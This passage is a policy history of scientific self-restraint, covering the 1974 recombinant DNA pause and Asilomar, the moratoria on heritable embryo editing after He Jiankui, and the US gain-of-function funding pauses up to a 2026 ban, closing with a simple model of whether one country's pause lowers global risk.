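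In June 1971 Mertz described the plan in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that an escaped strain might spread a cancer-causing gene through the human population, and telephoned Berg to try to stop the experiment. Berg saw no real danger at first, but consulted colleagues and suspended the work that winter (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Mertz also refused to continue, partly because genetic engineering in general made her uneasy.

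Berg's laboratory gave up only the last step, putting the hybrid DNA into living cells. In October 1971 a colleague, David Jackson, joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube. The next year Mertz and Ronald Davis found that an enzyme called EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts, so any two pieces cut with it join easily. Mertz used it to make more SV40 hybrids. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had cloned them, she said she had destroyed them in a steam steriliser. She and Davis published the method that November, which gave other laboratories most of what they needed to clone hybrid DNA themselves.

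Stanley Cohen, whose laboratory was down the hall from Berg's, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), soon used it. By March 1973, nine months after Mertz made her hybrids, they had joined two plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and got *E. coli* to copy the combined plasmid. By October, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Cohen and Boyer to clone frog DNA. He had not told Berg, who was upset to lose the race.

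Cohen and Boyer had not done the SV40 tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up two years earlier, but Time's *Doomsday* reports that some of the scientists asking for plasmids planned to do it. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. His refusal would probably have delayed the experiment by two or three years at most, and he could extend the delay only by getting everyone else to wait too.

### What the 1974 letter asked for

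Boyer announced the plasmid result at a conference in June 1973, and worried participants asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks. The academy turned to Berg, whose committee met at MIT in April 1974. Three months later he and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and two other leading journals. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

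- Building new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where those strains did not already have it. This also covered new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused tumours, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

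Berg's SV40 experiment fell under the second type, but Morrow's frog experiment under neither. The signers asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plan to put animal DNA into bacteria, because animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses.

Berg told Discover that the group had identified only three experiments that deserved caution, though people often describe the pause as a halt to all recombinant DNA research. He saw no harm in putting *E. coli* genes back into *E. coli*. A scientist who agreed to wait could therefore keep a laboratory busy with other work.

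The signers admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. But the pause was to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules spreading. The signers also called for an international meeting early the next year, so anyone who waited knew roughly when to expect a decision.

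### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause lifted with or without guidelines, and complained that nobody could measure the risks. The scientists were still deadlocked on the last evening, when several lawyers told them they could be personally liable for an accident. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Berg and the other organisers then wrote their proposals overnight, and nearly everyone accepted them the next morning.

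Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, proposed that containment should match the estimated risk. Physical barriers would keep organisms inside the laboratory. If the physical barriers failed, biological barriers would protect people, because scientists would use bacteria too weak to survive outside and plasmids that could not move into other bacteria.

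| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking | DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature |
| Low | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets | Frog DNA in bacteria, using the safest strains available |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | Animal virus DNA, or unsorted mammal DNA, in bacteria |
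| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | The more dangerous work with disease-causing organisms |

The conference now accepted the experiment Berg had given up in 1971, provided that it was done in a moderate-risk laboratory with weakened bacteria. It continued to defer cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing any culture of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product.

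A committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, adopted interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines graded physical containment from P1 to P4 and biological containment from EK1 to EK3. P1 required ordinary good laboratory practice, and P4 required the airlocks and showers used for the most dangerous known pathogens. EK1 bacteria were a standard laboratory strain that rarely settles in the human bowel. At EK2, on average no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, or up to about ten from a spilled millilitre of dense culture. For EK3, scientists also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

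The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978. Experience had shown little danger, and biologists had found that many animal genes contain stretches called introns. Animal cells remove introns before making a protein, but bacteria cannot, so a natural animal gene that ended up in *E. coli* was less likely to have any effect. The NIH still updates the guidelines and has tightened some parts while loosening others.

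### Whether scientists kept to the pause

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the voluntary pause as "universally observed". David Baltimore, who signed the letter calling for it, set aside his own polio experiments. The European Molecular Biology Organization offered its support the month the letter appeared, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes the organization as a key actor in drawing up guidelines on both continents.

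Compliance was also easier to achieve than it might seem. Cohen had isolated the most useful plasmid and Boyer's laboratory was a major source of EcoRI, so scientists who wanted to do the experiments often had to ask the letter's signers for materials and explain how they would use them. Physicists in 1940 had depended on one journal editor in a similar way. A violator would also have struggled to get credit, since publishing the result would have revealed the violation.

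But nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally" can only describe scientists who worked openly. Cobb (2025) says in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that before Asilomar the Soviet Union had already started FERMENT, a secret programme to develop biological weapons with recombinant DNA. It is unclear whether its scientists did any of the deferred experiments during those seven months, but the letter gave them no reason to wait.

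Some of the work also stopped for longer than seven months. Berg's experiment had been on hold for more than three years by the time of the conference, and scientists could not resume work that required weakened bacteria until someone had bred and tested them.

Discipline was weaker once researchers were competing to develop a product. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. He had apparently confused approval with certification. The laboratory discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the clones before eventually destroying them. An observer who spent about three months in Boyer's laboratory around then wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The cloning breached the later guidelines, not the pause, but it makes it harder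 to believe that scientists would have kept observing the 1974 pause through several years of competition.

### What the pause cost

The scientific delay was short, and the National Library of Medicine concludes that a common set of rules helped the research go forward safely afterwards. The people who had held back earliest fared worse. Berg's group lost its lead in cloning. Mertz left for England and other research, and neither she nor Morrow was legally recognized as an inventor. Stanford applied for a patent in Cohen's and Boyer's names in November 1974, while both were asking other scientists to wait. The application angered several colleagues, though it broke no promise because the letter covered only experiments.

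The politics took up more of Berg's time than the pause itself. Harvard's plan for a containment laboratory led the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, to halt recombinant DNA work for three months in 1976. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, none of which became law. Berg called the experience "nightmarish and disastrous", and Watson said scientists should be ashamed of the moratorium. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that local rules around Boston made the modern biotechnology industry possible.

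The rules affected who won the race to make human insulin in bacteria. Cloning the natural human gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer's new company, Genentech, avoided this requirement by paying chemists to build an artificial copy of the gene, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. By September 1978 it had bacteria making insulin. Yi argues that without Asilomar the race might have ended differently, but it is much less clear that patients would have got insulin sooner.

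The experiments turned out to be safer than the signers feared, so the pause may have prevented no accidents, but it was not a mistake. In 1973 Berg had tested his own staff and found antibodies to SV40 in all of them, so the virus was already getting from the bench into people, though none had fallen ill. Seven months was a short delay for checking whether bacteria could carry its genes further. Francis Black of Yale had argued against such caution at an earlier Asilomar meeting in January 1973, saying that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. But his argument applies better to volunteers in a laboratory than to the public, who had not agreed to the risk.

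### Weapons, ethics and self-regulation

Baltimore opened the 1975 conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and biological warfare, even though he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare. A working group on plasmids had drafted a statement calling for a treaty to ban the military use of altered microbes, but the organisers left it out. Baltimore explained that participants disagreed over whether such limits violated the freedom of inquiry. Berg proposed, as a compromise, that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available, and most participants accepted this.

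Berg later acknowledged that "we didn't discuss biological warfare", and Baltimore said they had believed, "somewhat naively", that every country would keep to the Biological Weapons Convention. Jacobsen (2026) treats the omission as a grave failure in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen’s Biological War*. The convention came into force a month after Asilomar, and in 1980 its members agreed that it covered recombinant DNA, so the omission left no lasting gap in the law. A resolution by molecular biologists would also hardly have stopped the Soviet programme. But laboratory containment does not protect against someone who intends to release an organism, and the conference gave governments no advice about that danger.

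The exclusion of ethics is harder to defend. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Alex Capron, a lawyer at the meeting, told the scientists that they were not competent to weigh the risks and benefits on society's behalf. The scientists also had a professional interest in the outcome. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's explanation that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

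The organisers argued in their defence that a debate about human nature would have prevented any agreement on laboratory safety. They were probably right, since the meeting nearly failed on safety alone. Cambridge's experience also suggests that the safety rules were reasonable. The city appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On their advice, the city essentially turned the NIH guidelines into local law. People with no career in the field had looked at the same risks and reached much the same conclusion, although their task did not include weapons or human genetic engineering.

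Self-regulation was also backed by the NIH's power to withdraw funding from laboratories that broke its rules. Private companies were outside that system. Cohen said Stanford would use its patent licences to make them comply, but universities that profit from licences are unlikely to police the companies that buy them.

These arguments continued at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls Asilomar a "remarkable success story". It says that private companies complied with the guidelines voluntarily and that Asilomar set norms that still influence debates over risky virus research. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes Asilomar's reputation as "near-mythic" and says its legacy is an approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. The organisers of an anniversary meeting accepted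 part of the criticism. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, reports that they put biological weapons on the agenda and invited people with a wider range of expertise and attitudes to biotechnology.

### The appeal against edited babies

Human genetic engineering, which Baltimore had kept off the agenda in 1975, became practical about forty years later. CRISPR–Cas9, a gene-editing tool, uses a short guide molecule to lead a cutting enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA. Changes to a patient's blood cells aren't inherited, but a change to a single-cell embryo can reach every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Biologists call this heritable or germline editing.

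In March 2015 a group that included Baltimore and Berg urged scientists not to try embryo editing in patients for the time being. They called Asilomar the "original discussions" of the subject. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be irresponsible until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Under its conclusions, laboratory research on embryos could continue.

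Berg's 1974 letter named particular experiments and called for a meeting within months to decide on them. The 2015 appeal against editing embryos set conditions that included society's agreement, but nobody had the job of declaring that society agreed, so the wait had no foreseeable end. An impatient scientist could also convince himself that the conditions had already been met.

In November 2018, at the second summit, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He Jiankui had used CRISPR to try to make the girls, known as Lulu and Nana, resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He also edited a third embryo. A Chinese court convicted him in December 2019, and he served three years in prison. China also changed its law. He Jiankui has since returned to gene-editing research without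 the Chinese government's support, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely.

In March 2019 several leading scientists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, under which governments would agree not to allow pregnancies from edited embryos "unless certain conditions are met". This would turn an appeal to researchers into a commitment by states. NIH director Francis Collins strongly backed the proposal, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reports that stem cell scientists disagreed about it. No such global agreement followed.

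### Ten more years, and companies that do not want to wait

On 27 May 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT), called for a ten-year global moratorium on embryo editing. Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says the call followed a conference in Washington that March, whose attendees included scientists, bioethicists and religious representatives. The organisations argued that there was too little evidence of safety, that few patients needed the technique while other therapies were improving quickly, and that the world had not agreed on the ethics (ISCT, 2025). Although this doesn't make their safety argument wrong, they have a commercial interest in keeping embryo editing and any scandal about it away from their field, because their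 members include companies that develop those other therapies.

The call has no legal force and is meant to guide national legislatures (BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). It included practical steps for countries and research institutions, such as stronger regulation of gene editing (Gizmodo's *When Will Genetically Modifying Our Children Go Mainstream*). Six months later the organisations repeated the call in response to what they called commercial efforts to normalise heritable editing, and rejected the claim that the technology was ready (ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

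Scientists continued their research within the limits that the 2015 summit had allowed. In June 2026 researchers reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage, which worried other scientists (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). According to the headline of a chemistry magazine article that month, listed by ISCT, base editing in embryos fixes some mutations and creates others. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, and biologists had hoped it would cause fewer accidental changes than ordinary CRISPR.

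Origin Genomics, a start-up in New York, is trying to solve that problem. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that its founder, Cathy Tie, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks, and that the company is testing its technology on cells. These tests do not violate the norm, which concerns pregnancies. But a company with investors has a reason to want the moratorium to end that a university laboratory may not have.

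Opponents renewed their case in August. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) want to wait at least another ten years, citing eugenics, unequal access, and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the edit. Mosaicism complicates testing because the few cells a clinic removes from an embryo may not match the rest.

### Who could defect, and who would know

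| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Editing embryos for birth, since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could defect | Laboratories with the right plasmids and enzymes, and secret state programmes | A team with gene-editing skills, a fertility clinic and willing parents |
| Who could see it | Suppliers of materials, colleagues and journal editors | The clinic, the parents and anyone they told |
| Who could punish it | The NIH, by withdrawing funds, and the profession | Courts and medical regulators, where the law allows |
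| When the wait would end | A conference early in 1975 | When safety and public agreement are sufficient, or after ten years under the 2025 proposal |

Many more people could defy the appeal against editing embryos than could have broken the 1974 pause, because CRISPR materials are easy to buy and fertility clinics operate in most countries. But the experiments deferred in 1974 were close to the everyday work of many ambitious laboratories, whereas very few biologists have a reason to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

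Violations are harder to detect because an edited child looks like any other and medical confidentiality protects the parents and the clinic. The world learned about the twins because He Jiankui wanted recognition. With both recombinant DNA and embryo editing, the desire for scientific credit made violations easier to discover, but a clinic that sells edits privately gets paid whether or not anyone else finds out. It would have to advertise for customers, though it could do so discreetly or from a country with weak rules.

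Punishment for embryo editing can be more severe than it was for recombinant DNA work, depending on where the work happens. In the 1970s, the NIH had power because it funded most of the laboratories that mattered, but it could not imprison anyone. China could imprison researchers for editing embryos, and it did. Since 2015, the US Congress has repeatedly used annual spending bills to stop the FDA from considering trials that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Neither country can stop a team from moving abroad, and scientific societies have little power over researchers who no longer need to publish in their journals.

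### Whether one violation means the norm failed

The 2015 appeal against editing embryos plainly failed Lulu and Nana. Nobody can reverse their edits, and it doesn't help them that thousands of other scientists complied. If the appeal was meant to prevent the birth of any edited child before the technique was safe, one defector was enough to defeat it. A single defector from the 1974 pause would have mattered less, because one laboratory cloning one virus gene would probably have harmed nobody.

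A norm can still work after someone breaks it if the reaction discourages the next person. When Clearview broke the technology companies' norm against face search, hundreds of police agencies became its customers. He Jiankui, however, went to prison after announcing the birth of babies from embryos he had edited. No other team has publicly announced such a birth in the eight years since, although CRISPR has become cheaper and more familiar.

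That record is encouraging, but it is hard to credit to the norm alone. The Chinese verdict would have frightened imitators even if no scientist had signed an appeal. Demand is small because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Editing still introduces unwanted changes, and a clinic that sold it now could expect lawsuits. Secret births are also possible, though families and staff would have to keep quiet for years.

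Scientists who disagree about eugenics or parental choice can still agree not to implant an embryo with damaged DNA. If Origin Genomics or a competitor makes editing reliable, that safety objection will weaken and the restraint will be harder to maintain. It will then depend on ethical questions that the Asilomar organisers avoided and that scientists have never agreed on.

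## Pauses on gain-of-function research

In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then voluntarily stopped such experiments for a year. Since 2014 the US government has paused funding for some of this work, resumed it under review, rewritten the review rules and, in July 2026, barred federal money for a much broader class of experiments. People who study dangerous viruses have spent more than a decade under rules that each administration has replaced, whereas the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 knew roughly when they would get a decision.

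### What counts as gain of function

Broadly, gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability. Genentech's insulin-making bacteria would qualify, though they no longer cause concern. In the study of infectious disease, the term usually means altering a disease-causing organism so that it spreads more easily, causes worse illness or infects new hosts. Scientists do this to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

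The dispute over gain-of-function research is only about work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. The pathogen could escape by accident, for instance by infecting a laboratory worker who does not feel ill. Publishing the work could also help someone make a weapon. Stopping the research reduces both dangers, but holding back publication does not prevent accidents.

Officials have struggled to find a term that covers exactly this class of research. The 2024 US policy referred to "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" because, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, "gain of function" was somewhat vague. A year later, a new administration went back to "gain of function" and added "dangerous" before it.

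### The bird flu papers

By 2011 the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, most of whom had been in contact with birds. It rarely passed from one person to another, and some virologists doubted that it could ever do so easily. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each found that an altered form of the virus could pass between ferrets, which catch and spread flu much as people do. Neither result proves that the altered viruses would spread among people, which nobody can ethically test.

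The two groups worked separately and finished at about the same time. If either had declined, the other would probably have built the capability anyway.

Supporters of publication said that laboratories monitoring bird flu could watch for the same changes in nature, and that governments would take the threat more seriously. Opponents said the papers amounted to instructions for making a pandemic virus. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, asked *Nature* and *Science* to print the main conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work, though it could not compel either journal to agree.

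The hold lasted about six months. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta that September, so other virologists knew it could be done. Cutting the details also required a way to get the full papers to the health officials and vaccine researchers who needed them, and the government never found a workable one. In March 2012 the board read revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that ferrets infected through the air did not die of the virus. The Dutch government required an export licence for Fouchier's paper, which it granted in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

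Fouchier and Kawaoka wanted to publish, unlike most of the American physicists who withheld fission papers during the war. Hundreds of people had already heard about the finished result that the board was trying to withhold. The US government seems to have recognised that this was too late to step in. The same week the board voted, it announced that federal agencies would review all the studies they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, including H5N1 (Akst, *Risky Research Review*). Such a review could catch a risky experiment before anyone did it.

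### The voluntary pause of 2012

On 20 January 2012, while the papers were still on hold, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They proposed a 60-day pause to give governments and scientists time to discuss the work, but it lasted a year.

The pause began after both groups had made their viruses, so it delayed follow-up experiments rather than the capability. The researchers could also still work on vaccines, surveillance and other flu research. But the signers worked in several countries and included the leaders of the two groups most likely to do the next experiment, so the pause covered much more of the field than any national rule could.

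The pause ended in January 2013 for researchers whose governments had settled the conditions for resuming. Researchers in the United States, or with American funding, still had to wait for new rules, so a laboratory with European funding could restart before one funded by the US government. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government issued two documents in February 2013 setting out policies for work on certain pathogens and toxins, including H5N1.

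The signers, who had the most to gain from resuming, decided for themselves that there had been enough discussion. They had no body like Berg's 1975 conference to approve the decision. The pause gave governments time to write rules, but it did not settle whether anyone should do these experiments at all, and by 2014 the argument had started again.

### From a funding pause to a ban

| Date | Work covered | What the government did |
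|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or transmissible in mammals | Paused federal funding, with exemptions |
| December 2017 | Enhancing pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Resumed funding, with extra review for the riskiest experiments |
| May 2024 | Enhanced pandemic pathogens and a wider group of dual-use studies | Expanded the reviews, to begin in May 2025 |
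| May 2025 | Making any infectious agent or toxin more harmful or transmissible, if the consequences could be serious | Ordered a suspension and a new policy |
| July 2026 | Seven kinds of outcome, for any harmful biological agent | Banned federal funding and set up review of borderline work |

The 2014 pause followed a series of accidents in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax, bird flu and smallpox. It stopped 21 projects that officials initially thought too risky to fund. Over the next three years, NIH exempted ten of them, which went ahead before the pause ended. Five were on flu and five were on MERS, a severe respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus.

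According to Britschgi (2025) in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, NIH kept funding another project during the pause, which involved gain-of-function research on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH officials have maintained that the work did not meet the pause's definition. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how an NIH committee allowed the project to proceed in 2016. The group, which campaigns against such research, says the emails show members discussing whether the project needed stricter scrutiny and then relying on assumptions instead of checking. Even if the committee was right, the agency funding the research was deciding whether its own pause applied.

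NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. Its director, Francis Collins, said the research helped scientists develop defences against fast-changing pathogens. Under the new framework, a panel at the health department weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest proposals. Klotz and Koblentz, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the framework's principles reasonable but wanted a stronger review process. According to Britschgi, the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments, because NIH first had to decide that an experiment needed the panel's attention. The panel let almost all of those it reviewed proceed unchanged, he wrote.

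The biosecurity board that had dealt with the bird flu papers began discussing reforms in January 2020 but put them aside so its members could work on the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, The New York Times, 2023). The policy that followed in May 2024 covered more experiments than the old rules but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists (Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long argued for tighter controls, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance, but he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the risky projects. Funding agencies kept the power to decide which projects needed the tougher review.

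The 2024 policy was never tested, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) notes that universities had already prepared to follow the policy. Two days after the order, NIH stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects. The replacement policy was due on 2 September but is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

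COVID-19 helped drive both the 2024 and the 2026 policies, although its origin is still disputed. Jay Bhattacharya, who now runs NIH, has asserted that gain-of-function research in Wuhan created the virus, while others think the evidence points to infected animals. The case for controlling this research does not depend on who is right. The 2014 funding pause came five years before the pandemic, and laboratory accidents would be no less likely if the virus came from an animal market.

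### What the 2026 policy prohibits

U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. The first is that it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
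- disrupting a useful immune response to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it
- making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated

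The second condition is that the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". Examples include an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals and a crop disease that closes export markets.

The policy has no list of pathogens. Its definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, spoil food or damage equipment. A huge number of ordinary experiments change one of the seven properties in one of these organisms, so the ban's reach depends almost entirely on the second condition. That condition is the vaguest part of the ban's definition. It requires researchers to judge how bad an experiment's consequences could be before they know its result.

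Another category is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after review. It covers experiments in which specialists would see a real chance of one of the outcomes, but not those in which an outcome is technically possible but highly unlikely.

A scientist who applies for federal money first has to state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If it might, the scientist and a university committee of at least five people weigh its risks and benefits. If the funding agency wants to go ahead, the scientist and committee prepare a fuller assessment and a plan for keeping the work out of the banned category. The agency sends these to a new government-wide review body, which has 90 days, where practicable, to make a recommendation. Reviews can take 30 days instead in a declared health or agricultural emergency, or when the work is critical to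 national security.

The new body is meant to fix a weakness shared by the earlier systems. Bhattacharya wrote in an opinion article that funding agencies would no longer grade their own homework. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their projects are not dangerous. Such audits would have been useful in the years when NIH referred hardly any projects to the health department's panel. But the funding agencies set the body up, and they still make the final decision on each grant. Britschgi reports that oversight fully outside the department that funds the research would require an act of Congress.

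Scientists must keep checking their experiments after they receive funding. If an experiment may have crossed into the banned category, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Grant agreements will also describe compliance as "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the law on defrauding the government, so a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. The penalties can apply to someone who failed to recognise an unexpected result as dangerous, as well as to someone who hid it.

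### What it leaves out

The ban applies only to federal money, so a company or foundation can still pay for the same experiment. A university that receives federal life sciences funds has to report such privately funded work each year, but the policy only "strongly encourages" universities to have procedures for stopping it. An institution with no federal funding does not have to report the work, though it may find it harder to get federal money later. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. The main existing control that applies regardless of who funds the work is a programme that regulates who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous agents.

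Purely computational research is mostly exempt too. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* quotes the passage that leaves it outside the ban, even when it involves designing new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes making the agent in a laboratory. Drawing the line there is sensible if the main fear is an accident, because a computer file cannot infect anyone, but less so if the fear is that someone will steal the design.

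The policy bars federal money for any life sciences research in countries of concern such as China, and allows it in other foreign countries only if the laboratory meets American safety standards. It does not apply to research that other governments fund, and the United States only "encourages" the rest of the world to stop.

### What has happened to the research

The clearest effect so far is that NIH suspended 40 projects in July 2025. About half involved tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) ("Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial"), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis kills many people, but scientists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic, because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses directly.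 NIH has since suspended at least several more projects.

The list contained almost no virology. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a longtime critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that it should have included dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu. Ebright accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report them. His explanation is an allegation, and NIH said at the time that it strongly supported the president's order. But supporters and opponents of the pause both thought it had stopped the wrong experiments.

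These projects are still on hold. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged research paused until the agency writes its own rules, which it had 120 days to do. In mid-November, when that deadline arrived, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the research as paused. A tuberculosis laboratory that lost its grant in July 2025 had by then been without it for about sixteen months, more than twice as long as the recombinant DNA pause lasted. Nobody has established how many of the projects ended for good, or whether any moved abroad.

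Scientists may also avoid work that the rules would allow. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy seemed "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. Lipsitch said that agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged from too permissive to too restrictive, although the government's summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, describes it as a single clear standard. Lipsitch's opinion carries particular weight because he wanted stricter controls.

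A chilling effect is hard to measure but reasonable to expect. A young researcher choosing between two projects has little reason to pick the one that could lose the whole university its grants if it produces an unexpected result.

The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would hinder the country's response to future outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer laboratories and training instead. Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, said in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that ending the funding undermines "our primary defense". Vangie Dennis, a nursing consultant, viewed the policy more favourably and saw it as emphasising careful oversight.

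These are forecasts, and the microbiologists' society represents people whose grants are at stake. None of the critics named an outbreak that gain-of-function research had stopped or a vaccine that would not exist without it. Such examples would be hard to find even if the research were valuable, because basic research usually helps in combination with much other work. The policy also permits the development of essential medical products. The critics' best evidence is the list of suspended projects, since delaying research on tuberculosis and protective antibodies does obvious harm and prevents few accidents.

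### Whether one country's pause lowers the world's risk

Supporters of these pauses say that running fewer dangerous experiments reduces the chance of a catastrophic accident. Opponents reply that pathogens cross borders, so Americans will be in more danger if the work moves to a less careful country.

A simple calculation helps to find where they disagree. Let *s* be the share of the world's risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic that comes from the work a country pauses. Let *r* be the fraction of that work which someone else then does, and *m* how risky it is in the new place compared with the old one. After the pause, the world's risk is

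1 − *s*(1 − *rm*)

times what it was. Suppose the paused work accounts for 40 per cent of the risk, a quarter of it moves, and it is twice as dangerous in its new home. The world's risk then falls by 20 per cent. If half of it moves, the risk does not change at all, and if more than half moves, the pause makes things worse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

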